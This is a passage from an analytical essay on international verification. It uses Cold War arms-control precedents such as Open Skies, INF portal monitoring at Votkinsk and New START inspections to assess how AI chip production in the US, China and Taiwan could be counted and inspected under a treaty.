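By 2020 the members had made more than 1,500 flights. It is less clear how much the two largest powers learned from them, because both had satellites, and American ones could see much finer detail than 30 cm. Satellites may be one reason the treaty was possible. By 1992 Moscow had far less to lose from aerial photography than in 1955, because the US had been photographing the country from space for three decades. The end of the Cold War also mattered.

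The US left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. It complained that Russia had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, kept aircraft away from part of the Georgian border, and refused a flight over a military exercise in 2019. The Trump administration also said that Russia was using the images to plan attacks on American infrastructure. Soviet negotiators had made a similar accusation against Washington in 1957. Supporters of the treaty answered that the parties should settle these disputes within it, and that American allies relied on the flights.

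Once the US had left, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass on what they saw. Moscow asked them to promise not to share images with Washington, was not satisfied with their answers, and left in December 2021. The quotas balanced flights only between members, so they could not keep the exchange balanced after the US left and its allies stayed.

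### What carries over to chip production

The same rules could benefit the two countries unequally for chips, as they would have for air bases. If both countries promised to publish their main chip designer's quarterly revenue from AI chips, Beijing would learn almost nothing new about Nvidia, while Washington would get figures that Huawei does not break out in its accounts. American officials in 1955 had no doubt about which side would learn more, but that would be harder to judge for a full exchange of accurate chip counts. Each country would correct its estimate of the other's production, and Beijing's error is larger in computing power while Washington's is larger in percentage terms.

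The 1957 argument over zones would probably return in negotiations over chips. If each side could inspect every advanced foundry on the other's territory, China would have to open SMIC's plants, but the rule would leave out TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which make most of Nvidia's dies. Bulganin similarly complained that Eisenhower's proposal left out American bases abroad. Eisenhower replied in his 1956 letter that inspection could extend to them if the host countries agreed. A chip agreement would likewise need cooperation from Taiwan, and from South Korea for memory. Beijing's claim to Taiwan would make even the wording difficult.

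China could also repeat Molotov's objection and refuse to reveal its production before the US agrees to any limit. A staged exchange like the one in the August 1955 plan might help, in which the US answers each batch of Chinese figures with its own figures and perhaps a first limit. The fear of giving away targets also applies today, because inspectors who learned which plants supply Huawei would know which ones to hit with export controls.

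Parts of the 1992 treaty would transfer fairly easily. The two sides could agree on a yearly number of visits, use counting equipment that both had examined, and each keep a copy of the readings. Sharing the readings with every other member would be harder because, while a photograph of an airfield has little commercial value, figures for wafer starts and yield would be very useful to a foundry's competitors.

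The weakness that Khrushchev wanted to hide has no close equivalent in chips. Outsiders already believe that Huawei is far behind Nvidia. China might have reasons to hide its production figure whether it is higher or lower than outsiders think, because a higher one could provoke tighter export controls and a lower one could weaken China's position in trade talks. The US is also less open about chips than it was about its air force in 1955, since Google doesn't publish how many chips it has.

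The US could eventually count Soviet bombers and launch sites without Moscow's consent because they stood in the open. The biggest difference with chips is that satellites can't count wafers inside a plant. To check SMIC's output directly, Washington would need China's consent to put inspectors or instruments inside the plants.

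## Inspectors at missile factory gates

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It also let each country station inspectors permanently at the exits of one of the other's missile plants to check what came out. This is called portal monitoring, and few other arms control measures have come as close to counting a rival's production. Soviet and later Russian inspectors stayed in Utah for almost 13 years. American inspectors stayed in Russia for 21 years, until Russia refused to continue an arrangement that by then covered only Russian production.

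### Two plants and 30 inspectors each

The American side was particularly insistent on portal monitoring, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. Its main concern was a plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km from Moscow. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars, so an SS-20 might have left in an SS-25's canister. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, so inspectors needed to detect a 20 cm difference inside a closed railcar.

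The US inspection agency's official history, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, describes the rules. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence, watch the exits and measure anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned item, but they could not enter the plant. Eight times a year, American inspectors could also look inside the opened canister of a missile they chose at random. For the other missiles, they planned to use CargoScan, an X-ray machine that would measure each missile's second stage through the railcar and canister.

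Soviet inspectors went to Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. The Americans had to declare any vehicle big enough to hold a Pershing first stage, and the inspectors then measured its cargo. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans' inspection equipment was much more elaborate than the Soviets'.

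| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Up to 30 Americans | Up to 30 Soviets |
| Banned items it had made | SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23 missiles | Pershing II rocket motors |
| Status in 1988 | Still assembling SS-25s | No Pershing motors since June 1987 |
| Fence to patrol | 4.7 km | 3.2 km |
| Cameras in mid-1989 | 28 | 4 |
| Measuring tools | Infrared scanner, later X-rays | Tape, fixed rod and striped pole |

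### How the CargoScan dispute ended

US officials considered their monitoring incomplete without CargoScan, an X-ray machine that wasn't ready to use until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. The American commander answered that the treaty and a recent agreement on procedures already authorised the machine.

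On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to leave it in a building in the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments talked. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, on 9 March Soviet officials announced they were taking it away. The American commander had the railcar photographed and used his right to look inside the canister. Two more missiles left that day after inspection by hand but without a scan.

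Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. Teams of experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the machine that met the Soviet concerns without weakening it. The machine was scanning railcars by the end of March.

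The dispute was fairly small, and the two governments settled it within a month. It helped that the inspectors had another way to check a missile when the machine was unavailable, and that they could keep the disputed railcar in sight. The concern about tapes would probably come up again in a chip plant, where the owner would want to know what else an instrument recorded and who kept the data.

### Was it an equal exchange?

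The two countries had the same number of inspectors and nearly the same rights, and each paid close attention to how the other treated its inspectors. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, so the American commanders flew to Magna to see for themselves.

But the American inspectors could learn much more than the Soviet ones. Magna had stopped making Pershing motors a year before the treaty took effect, so Soviet inspectors spent almost 13 years confirming that production had not restarted. The wider Hercules works also made motors for two larger American missiles, the MX and the Trident II, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). But the Soviets monitored only one of its plants. The Americans, meanwhile, watched one of the Soviet Union's most modern missiles leave its final assembly line.

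One clause shows that Votkinsk was the real reason for the arrangement. If, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled a banned one, both countries would lose the right to monitor. Soviet inspectors' access to the Magna plant in Utah therefore depended on what the Soviet Union was making. According to the official history, the United States offered the plant "for reasons of reciprocity". Moscow presumably accepted the imbalance because it wanted the treaty, which removed American missiles from Western Europe.

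*Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2010 report on a later treaty, valued the access highly. It said Votkinsk had let the United States observe Russian missile production for more than 20 years. It also found that as inspectors visited bases and learned their routines, it became clear that some earlier American estimates of Soviet weapons production had been too high. The committee acknowledged that the end of the Cold War had also changed Russian forces and American perceptions of them.

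### START leaves one side watching

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which took effect in December 1994, limited long-range nuclear forces and gave the inspections at Votkinsk a second purpose. It capped the warheads on mobile intercontinental missiles. These missiles are hard to count by satellite because they can be moved and hidden, but American inspectors could count them as they left the factory.

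When the two sides negotiated START, both expected to deploy mobile missiles of this kind, so they agreed to monitor Votkinsk and a plant in Promontory, Utah (Gottemoeller 2020, *The New START Verification Regime*). The United States then cancelled its mobile missile, which made monitoring at Promontory unnecessary, according to Rose Gottemoeller, who later led the American team for START's successor. At Magna, the last Russian inspectors went home when the INF Treaty's 13-year inspection period ended in May 2001 (Deseret News, *Work done — Russian inspectors to go home*). The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START.

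For the next eight years only the United States had inspectors at a missile factory gate, and they left on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired. A source close to the talks on a new treaty complained that Russia had not monitored a similar American plant since 2001, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009).

### Who gave up Votkinsk, and why

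The Senate committee gives three reasons for ending the monitoring. The new treaty, New START, had no separate limit on mobile missiles, so there was less need to count them at the gate. Russia would give notice before new missiles left the plant. And Russia had said years earlier that it would oppose any extension, because it had no similar American plant to monitor. The committee adds that neither the Bush nor the Obama administration insisted on keeping the inspectors.

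Gottemoeller instead stresses that the monitoring was expensive and, in 20 years of looking for new SS-20s, had found none. She also argues that it would have missed the INF violation that the US later accused Russia of committing. That violation involved a cruise missile made somewhere other than Votkinsk, and the US discovered it by monitoring flight tests. She was defending a treaty she had negotiated, but this point is strong, because inspectors at one plant's gate can't detect production at another plant.

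Leaked American cables suggest that Washington was less willing to leave than these accounts imply. *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov 2021), a study for a Moscow think tank, uses them to reconstruct the talks. The first American draft proposed continuing the monitoring on a reciprocal basis. Anatoly Antonov, the chief Russian negotiator, replied that the US should have no illusion that Russia would reconsider closing the Votkinsk facility.

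The Americans then offered to give up the inspectors in return for an identifying number on every mobile missile, 60 hours' notice before each one left the plant, and a camera at the rail exit with a satellite link to the US. They were willing to put a camera at a similar American plant, and suggested letting Russians have a permanent presence outside the nuclear storage sites at two American submarine bases. Russia rejected both the camera and the presence at the bases. According to Semenov, it would not accept restrictions that applied only to Russia, and its defence ministry saw no value in more access to the American sites.

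American politicians argued over which administration was to blame. Paula DeSutter, who had handled verification under Bush, told The Washington Times (2009) that her team's proposal had left out Votkinsk because it limited warheads but not missiles. She thought the Obama team had good reason to keep the inspectors because it wanted to limit both. Obama officials told Congress that they "got stuck" with a deal their predecessors had made.

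Russia's objection was probably decisive, since the Americans began by asking to stay. But the US gave way more easily because New START had no separate limit on mobile missiles.

While START was in force, Russia tolerated the monitoring for eight years despite unequal production. The imbalance became a problem when START expired and Washington needed Russia's consent again. Russia would not accept formally equal rights when it alone was making the missiles that inspectors would count. The US offered different access in return, but Russia didn't want it.

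A chip agreement could fail in the same way. Because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's dies in Taiwan, Chinese inspectors at an American plant might see as little as the Soviets did at Magna. Beijing might accept such an agreement at first but later refuse to renew it.

### What New START used instead

Under New START, which took effect in 2011, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the US could point satellites at the plant. It also had to report when the missile arrived, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The same rules applied to American missiles.

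Every missile and heavy bomber on both sides had a unique identifier in a shared database. The Russians resisted this too, at one point claiming that numbers on the side of a missile would interfere with its flight. The two presidents eventually had to discuss it, and the sides agreed to use the serial numbers already on the weapons. According to Semenov, Russia accepted identifiers because they covered all the strategic missiles of both countries, not just Russia's mobile ones.

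Each side could make up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at storage sites and similar places. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them. If an object was supposed to be a decoy, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that it was not nuclear.

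The Senate committee thought that a few years of clean inspections would be good evidence against large-scale cheating. A simple calculation supports this. If a share *f* of missiles carried extra warheads and inspectors chose missiles at random, then:

chance of finding no violation in *n* inspections = (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10% of missiles were in violation, ten inspections would miss all of them 35% of the time, and thirty inspections, or three years' worth, would miss all of them 4% of the time. If 5% were in violation, thirty inspections would miss all of them 21% of the time. The committee also warned that a single discrepancy might be an honest mistake and that some missiles could be away from base during an inspection.

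### How New START's inspections stopped

The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia formally suspended them, again complaining of unequal access. Ritter (2022), a former American inspector at Votkinsk, reported Russia's claim that the US was demanding access for its own inspectors while denying it to Russia's.

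In January 2023 the US declared that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections, and on 21 February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Russia stopped sending data and notifications. Putin said Russia would resume participation only if the US ended its support for Ukraine and arms talks included France and Britain, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The US stopped providing data on 1 March and notifications on 1 June, as the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) records.

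New START remained in force until February 2026, so for almost six years it had limits but no inspections. The parties stopped cooperating because of a war unrelated to how warheads were counted, and there is little sign that the inspection methods had failed. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly stop cooperation on a chip agreement.

### From dozens of missiles to millions of chips

Russia built "dozens of missiles" during the 15 years of START monitoring, according to The Washington Times. Even 100 missiles would be only one about every eight weeks, and each filled a railcar. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 works out to about 4,100 a day, and its Nvidia estimate to about 16,000. Inspectors who missed 1% of Huawei's output would miss 15,000 chips, whereas 1% of a few dozen missiles is less than one missile.

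Missile inspections also relied on missiles being large. Inspectors at Magna could let any vehicle too small to hold a Pershing first stage pass without inspection. New START had a similar rule at bases. Within an hour of learning which base the inspectors had chosen, the host had to stop removing missiles, or anything large enough to hold one, from that base. A finished AI chip fits in a hand, so the same rule at a chip plant would cover almost every bag and box.

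Random checks would work better at this scale than measuring every item. The formula above gives nearly the same result for a stock of 5 million chips as for 500 missiles, so inspectors could test a register of serial numbers with a few hundred checks. But to find out whether a plant had made chips that were not on the register, they would still need a reliable count at the gate or records from inside.

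## Proposals to monitor foundries, memory plants and packaging plants on both sides

Serial-number checks can't find a chip that never got a serial number, so several proposals for AI agreements would also put monitors in or around the plants that make chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six call for tracking chip production, but only three call for inspecting chip plants. American companies get most of their chips from plants in Taiwan, a basic difficulty for the United States that the proposals barely address.

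### What the proposals ask of a factory

The most complete treaty text is Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI much smarter than humans. A technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes AI chips or might be making them. Monitoring would begin with the fabrication of logic dies and HBM and continue until the finished chips were in a declared data center. A plant without workable monitoring would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body approved its arrangements. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to a future annex.

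An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, could also cap annual AI chip production. The cap is meant to stop a country from building up a large supply and then leaving the agreement. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, even between members. Washington could therefore block ASML's sales to SMIC, as export controls partly do now, but Beijing could presumably block ASML's sales to TSMC.

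Koopmanschap and Barten consider control of new chips feasible because, as a last resort, production could be halted by stopping only a few plants. They say they assess only technical feasibility and leave out sovereignty and how the US and China would check each other's enforcement, both of which matter a lot here. Beijing could decide on its own to open SMIC's plants and keep them running, but if Taiwan refused to admit Chinese inspectors, a halt could stop most of Nvidia's production. Beijing could bring this about deliberately by insisting on terms that Taiwan was sure to refuse.

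Inspectors could verify a complete halt in production more easily than a limit on it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a plant has shut down. But SMIC's advanced lines also make phone processors, so China would have to stop making those too or let inspectors check that the lines were producing only phone chips.

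Scher and Thiergart propose registering the main production sites, monitoring fabrication plants continuously and following each chip to its data center. They also suggest that countries may need to examine each other's chip designs and test finished chips, in case a government has tampered with them during production.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. For China, an estimate based on lithography machines would be about 30 times too high to be of much use, even counting only one year's purchases. Wasil and colleagues also say that inspectors could tell fairly easily what kinds of chip a plant can make by looking for extreme ultraviolet machines. That is true of TSMC, but SMIC makes Ascend dies without any such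 machines, so their absence is weak evidence that a plant can't make AI chips.

The most practical plan is in an appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Each state would declare its AI chips and the machines that make them. Baker then considers how a state could produce chips secretly:

| Way to cheat | Checks that Baker suggests |
|---|---|
| Under-report what declared machines produce | Counters on the machines or their power supply; records of material purchases; monitors at the exits |
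| Install undeclared machines in a declared plant | Searches for extra machines; comparison of the building with its declared layout; monitors at the exits |
| Build a secret plant | Satellites and other intelligence; toolmakers' sales records; inspections of suspicious sites |

Baker thinks machine counters, searches for hidden machines and spot checks on declared chips could together give at least a 90% chance of detecting a serious diversion. He bases this judgement on nuclear inspections, since nobody has tried the scheme at a chip plant. His cost estimate assumes that inspectors can measure output without interrupting production, and he warns that costs could be much higher if they can't. He offers the scheme as an illustration of what is possible, not as a recommendation.

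### Four places to count

One advantage of counting wafers as they leave the fabrication plant is that there are few of them. A month's Ascend wafers would fit in one large truck. An inspector who could look at a wafer would also get some evidence of the chip type from the grid of dies. A wafer holds about 143 Ascend 950 dies but about 460 phone dies of 137 mm².

A wafer count doesn't show how many dies work, and it reveals the plant's capacity and product mix. Counters on the lithography machines would reveal more, because an expert could use the number of exposures per wafer to help work out how the plant builds its finest layers. A designer could also disguise an AI chip by splitting it into several small dies, so that its wafers looked like wafers of phone chips.

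Inspectors could next count dies when the plant tests them on each wafer. Counting the dies that pass removes the uncertainty about yield, but it reveals the yield, one of a foundry's most sensitive figures, to inspectors. The plant also decides what counts as a pass, and that standard is somewhat arbitrary because chipmakers often sell partly faulty dies with the bad sections switched off.

If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for 910C dies and reported a yield of 18% when the true yield was 39%, it would hide about 4 million working dies a year, enough for 1.6 million chips after packaging losses of 20%. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count every die and watch the plant destroy almost 12 million rejects a year.

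Monitoring HBM deliveries would be much less intrusive. Inspectors could count sealed packs of memory stacks on the loading dock, and the sender's records should match the receiver's. A US export rule already creates a similar paper trail for some shipments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, one licence exception requires the packaging site to confirm in writing to the memory maker that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer.

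This count would show how much memory each customer buys but almost nothing about how the supplier makes it. It would miss every chip without HBM, probably including half of Huawei's output this year. It would also miss smuggled stacks and stacks bought before monitoring began. A memory maker could evade it by shipping unstacked memory dies as ordinary memory and having someone else stack them.

Finally, inspectors could count finished packages, the unit that an agreement would most likely limit. They would learn a country's total output, which it would declare anyway, and perhaps its packaging yield. They would not need to see how the foundry makes transistors.

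A plant could still cheat by reporting good packages as failures. If 80% of Huawei's packages work, making 1.5 million finished chips takes nearly 1.9 million attempts, and reporting a 70% yield would hide about 190,000 chips. The draft treaty's rule for decommissioned chips would help. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission.

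| Counting point | What it shows | Secrets at risk | Main ways to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers leaving the plant | A rough upper limit on logic dies | Capacity, product mix, some process details | Pass AI wafers off as phone wafers |
| Dies passing test | Working logic dies | Yield and test methods | Record good dies as scrap |
| HBM deliveries | An upper limit on chips with HBM | Customers' order sizes | Use other memory, old stock or smuggled stacks |
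| Finished packages | Finished AI chips | Output by customer, packaging yield | Use a secret packaging plant; report false failures |

Finished packages look like the best of the four, provided that the same monitors record the dies and memory coming in. They could then check that nothing had gone missing:

unexplained dies = dies received − dies in finished chips − dies in destroyed rejects − dies still in store

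The foundry would report how many large dies it sent to each packager, and monitors would compare this with what arrived. If a foundry shipped 2 million dies and the declared packagers received 1.7 million, the monitors would ask about the other 300,000. Nobody would need to enter the fabrication plant, but the check would depend on the foundry keeping honest shipping records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, since information that proves a state's compliance may also make it less secure. A packaging count reveals relatively little beyond the number the state has to prove.

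Monitoring packaging plants would work better for American chips than for Chinese ones. TSMC dominates the packaging of leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale. China has several capable packaging firms, and Huawei's partners are not well documented. Packaging plants are also cheaper to build than fabrication plants and easier to overlook. China's supply chain is probably narrowest where logic dies leave the few plants that can make them. If Washington doubted the shipping records, it would want monitors at those plants too, and Beijing could then demand the same at TSMC.

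### Telling an AI chip from other chips

The draft treaty seems to contradict itself on how easy AI chips are to recognise. One note says it is hard to tell what a chip does from its outward appearance, while another calls AI chips "easily differentiated" by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

How easily an inspector can identify an AI chip depends on the stage of production. Before the packager fits a metal lid, an inspector can see the memory stacks next to the logic dies. With the lid on, the package looks much like any other large processor, although an X-ray would still show its layout. The matrix circuits are harder to identify at any stage without the design file or a performance test. The Sophgo orders showed that even a foundry can be wrong about what it is making.

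If inspectors looked only for HBM, Huawei's 950PR would probably pass as an ordinary processor. The US foundry rule has a better test. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a packager can clear a chip by attesting that the whole package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit starts at 35 billion.

Inspectors could estimate a chip's transistor count from the area of its dies and the density of the process. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, so the 950PR's two 400 mm² dies would have about 90 billion. Even at half that density, the chip would be well over the limit. A 137 mm² phone processor made on the same process would have about 15 billion. The test adds up all the dies in a package, so splitting a chip into small dies wouldn't evade it.

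The test would also catch large gaming graphics chips and server processors. Inspectors could take samples of these and measure how fast they do the arithmetic that AI uses. This would reveal little that is secret, since companies advertise their chips' speed. But a manufacturer could set chips to run slowly during the test and unlock them later, so inspectors should be suspicious of a large die that performs badly.

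Borrowing the American rule raises another difficulty. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the rule doesn't accept this attestation for chips packaged in Macau or in a group of restricted countries that includes China. Washington presumably wouldn't accept it from a Chinese packager under a treaty either, so someone Washington trusted would have to measure the dies.

### Whose plants would have to open

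| Stage | Huawei's chips | American companies' chips |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | SMIC and perhaps a few other plants, all in China | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, with some production in Arizona |
| HBM | CXMT and XMC, in China | SK Hynix and Samsung, mainly in South Korea; Micron, which makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan |
| Advanced packaging | Partners presumably in China | TSMC, in Taiwan |
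| Who could admit inspectors | Beijing | Mainly Taipei and Seoul |

Beijing could order every Chinese plant on this list to admit inspectors. Washington can demand records from TSMC and restrict its access to American technology, but it cannot let Chinese inspectors into a plant in Taiwan. There is some precedent for other governments giving consent, since five Western European countries that hosted American missiles agreed in 1987 to let Soviet inspectors visit the bases.

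In South Korea the main obstacle is probably commercial. Beijing and Seoul have diplomatic relations, but Samsung and SK Hynix compete with China's CXMT and would worry about industrial espionage. They would more readily accept inspectors who only counted sealed packs at the loading dock.

Inspecting plants in Taiwan would be much harder, because Beijing claims the island as part of China and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's government would have to let Chinese officials into some of its most valuable plants, where they might learn about security, staffing and power supplies as well as chips. Signing an inspection agreement with Taipei would also be a problem for Beijing, because it would imply that Taiwan was a separate state. If Beijing called the visits domestic inspections, Taipei would almost certainly refuse them.

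The dispute would affect the wording of Article VI. The draft treaty puts duties on its member states and presumes that sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members will be refused. Beijing would say that China's signature covered Taiwan, which neither Taipei nor Washington would accept. But if Taiwan were outside the agreement, the presumption of refusal would apply to ASML's sales of chipmaking machines to TSMC. Negotiators would probably need a special status for Taiwan, which already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory".

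### Getting a count out of Taiwan

Taiwan could have its own officials count TSMC's chips and send the figures to both governments. This would avoid the sovereignty problem, and Beijing could compare the figures with Nvidia's accounts and the memory makers' sales. But if every host government counted its own plants' chips, Chinese officials would count Huawei's, and Washington would get another Chinese declaration with no independent check on it.

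A third-party inspectorate looks more promising and has a good precedent in Taiwan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped recognising Taiwan's government in 1971 but has continued to inspect nuclear material there, under an agreement that the United States is also party to. The agency describes its relations with the authorities in Taiwan as non-governmental, and Beijing has tolerated the arrangement for decades. A chip inspectorate could use similar language and send staff from neither the United States nor China.

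The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors in Taiwan help to prevent a Taiwanese bomb, which Beijing and Washington both oppose, while chip inspectors would report on an industry that supplies the United States and competes with China's. Taiwan might therefore want substantial concessions in return, such as guaranteed access to chipmaking machines. The inspectorate would also need staff who understand chip packaging, many of whom would have worked for TSMC or its competitors.

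Cameras could reduce the number of people on site. The draft treaty cites the IAEA's network of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and its more than 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that remote video inspections are easier to rig than in-person visits and that AI could create a false feed. Footage from a fixed camera in a tamper-evident case would be harder to fake than a video tour, but someone both sides trusted would still have to install and service the camera.

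Sealed logs would be a useful addition. Baker mentions the IAEA's "mailbox declarations" and suggests that sites could have to hold AI chips for a minimum period before shipping them. A packaging plant's operator might enter each day's serial numbers in a sealed log and keep the chips for three days. During that time, inspectors could arrive unannounced, open the log and check it against the chips. The operator wouldn't know when they would come, so it would have to keep an accurate log every day.

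At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2026, Nvidia produces about 48,000 chips in three days, worth $1.9 billion at an assumed $40,000 each. Nvidia would still sell these chips, but three days later, so the delay would cost far less than a halt. The method also needs cameras or people at the exits, because the operator could leave chips out of the log and move them out by another door.

Washington could avoid the problem of access to Taiwan by admitting inspectors to packaging plants in the United States, but this would show Beijing very little at present because TSMC packages Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Inspectors could instead count chips as they arrive at American data centers. They would miss chips that American companies install abroad, but unlike inspectors in Taiwan, they would learn how many chips are in the United States.

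Of these options, a third-party inspectorate with cameras and sealed logs seems the most workable, because the same people and equipment could be used in China. It would still need Taiwan's consent, and none of the proposals includes a plan for getting it.

### What each side would learn

Washington would gain a direct count of finished Ascends by model, including those without HBM. It would no longer have to choose between estimates as far apart as 200,000 and 800,000 for the same year. The records of incoming dies would also show how many came from SMIC and how many from Huawei's remaining stock of TSMC dies. Washington would not learn SMIC's total capacity, because the count would exclude phone processors.

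Beijing would improve on estimates of Nvidia's output that are already fairly good and learn more about Google's and Amazon's in-house chips. It would also get the information earlier, since monitors at TSMC's packaging lines would probably have seen many of Nvidia's Rubin chips weeks or months before the revenue appeared in Nvidia's accounts. Investors would pay well for such figures, so the inspectorate would have to guard them closely.

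The same number of spot checks would not give both sides the same assurance. Baker uses the same formula as the one for missile inspections, solved for the number of items to check:

chips to check = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here *p* is the desired chance of detection, *M* is the number of missing or falsified chips, and *N* is the total on the register. Inspectors would have to check about 340 chips to have a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 were missing. They would have to check about 1,360 to have the same chance of noticing that 10,000 of Nvidia's 5.9 million were missing. If the agreement allowed 340 checks on each side, Beijing's chance of noticing the missing Nvidia chips would be only about 44%.

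## How Chinese self-sufficiency and American fabs would change what each side sees

An inspection agreement could take years to negotiate, and both supply chains are changing in the meantime. China is replacing the foreign suppliers whose records help outsiders estimate its output. TSMC is moving some production of American-designed chips to Arizona, where Washington could admit inspectors without asking Taipei. Chinese output will probably become harder for Washington to estimate, while Beijing should still be able to estimate American output about as well as it can now.

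| Input to Huawei's chips | Foreign share now | Chinese replacement | Foreign record at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | Almost every machine in use | About 25 machines by the end of 2027 | ASML's sales and service records |
| Other fabrication tools | About 65% of tools installed in 2025 | One memory maker aims for 70% Chinese tools | Foreign toolmakers' sales |
| HBM | In about two-thirds of the 2026 Ascends that use HBM | 100,000 wafers a month in 2028 | Sales by Korean memory makers and their distributors |
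| Logic dies | Leftover TSMC dies in the 910C | SMIC, already the main source for the 950 | TSMC's wafer records |
| Packaging | Some of the tools | Chinese packagers already do the work | Foreign toolmakers' sales |

### Lithography and the other tools

Chinese chipmakers had received about 343 of ASML's immersion machines by early 2026, according to a Washington think tank's count reported in *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). About 270 of them are a single model that can print 7-nanometer logic. ASML presumably knows each machine's serial number and original delivery address, so an inspector could take ASML's list into a plant and ask about any missing machines.

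Chinese-made machines wouldn't be on that list. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned firm founded in 2023, makes them, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters report. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. It reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Even if all 25 worked and ASML sold nothing more to China, they would be about 7% of China's immersion machines at the end of 2027. ASML is still selling to China, whose share of the company's system sales rose from 14% to 23% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. ASML's records should therefore stay useful for years, unless Aishengna expands much faster than planned.

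The bigger worry is that if companies close to Huawei supplied the machines for Huawei's own plants, no independent seller would have a record of them. UDN's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色* relays a *Financial Times* report that Huawei coordinates China's work on lithography machines, lenses and light sources. Yuliangsheng, a spin-off from the toolmaker SiCarrier, has a machine in testing at SMIC and on Huawei's own production lines. The Standard reports that Aishengna shares Yuliangsheng's address and has absorbed its team. The test machine's lens reportedly still comes from Zeiss in Germany, possibly through China's second-hand market, and Huawei's investment arm is backing a Chinese replacement.

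China has never been able to buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so building its own would not deprive outsiders of any sales records. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the official target is for China's prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Staff at a Chinese company that exhibited an EUV light source in 2026 say in *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) that the company needs another three to five years to reach series production. ASML's chief executive says China has "a very, very long way to go", though he has an obvious interest in saying so (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*). If China does get working EUV machines, they could print a fine layer in one exposure instead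 of the current two to four. Outsiders who estimate wafer output from the number of machines would then have to guess both that number and how many exposures each wafer needed.

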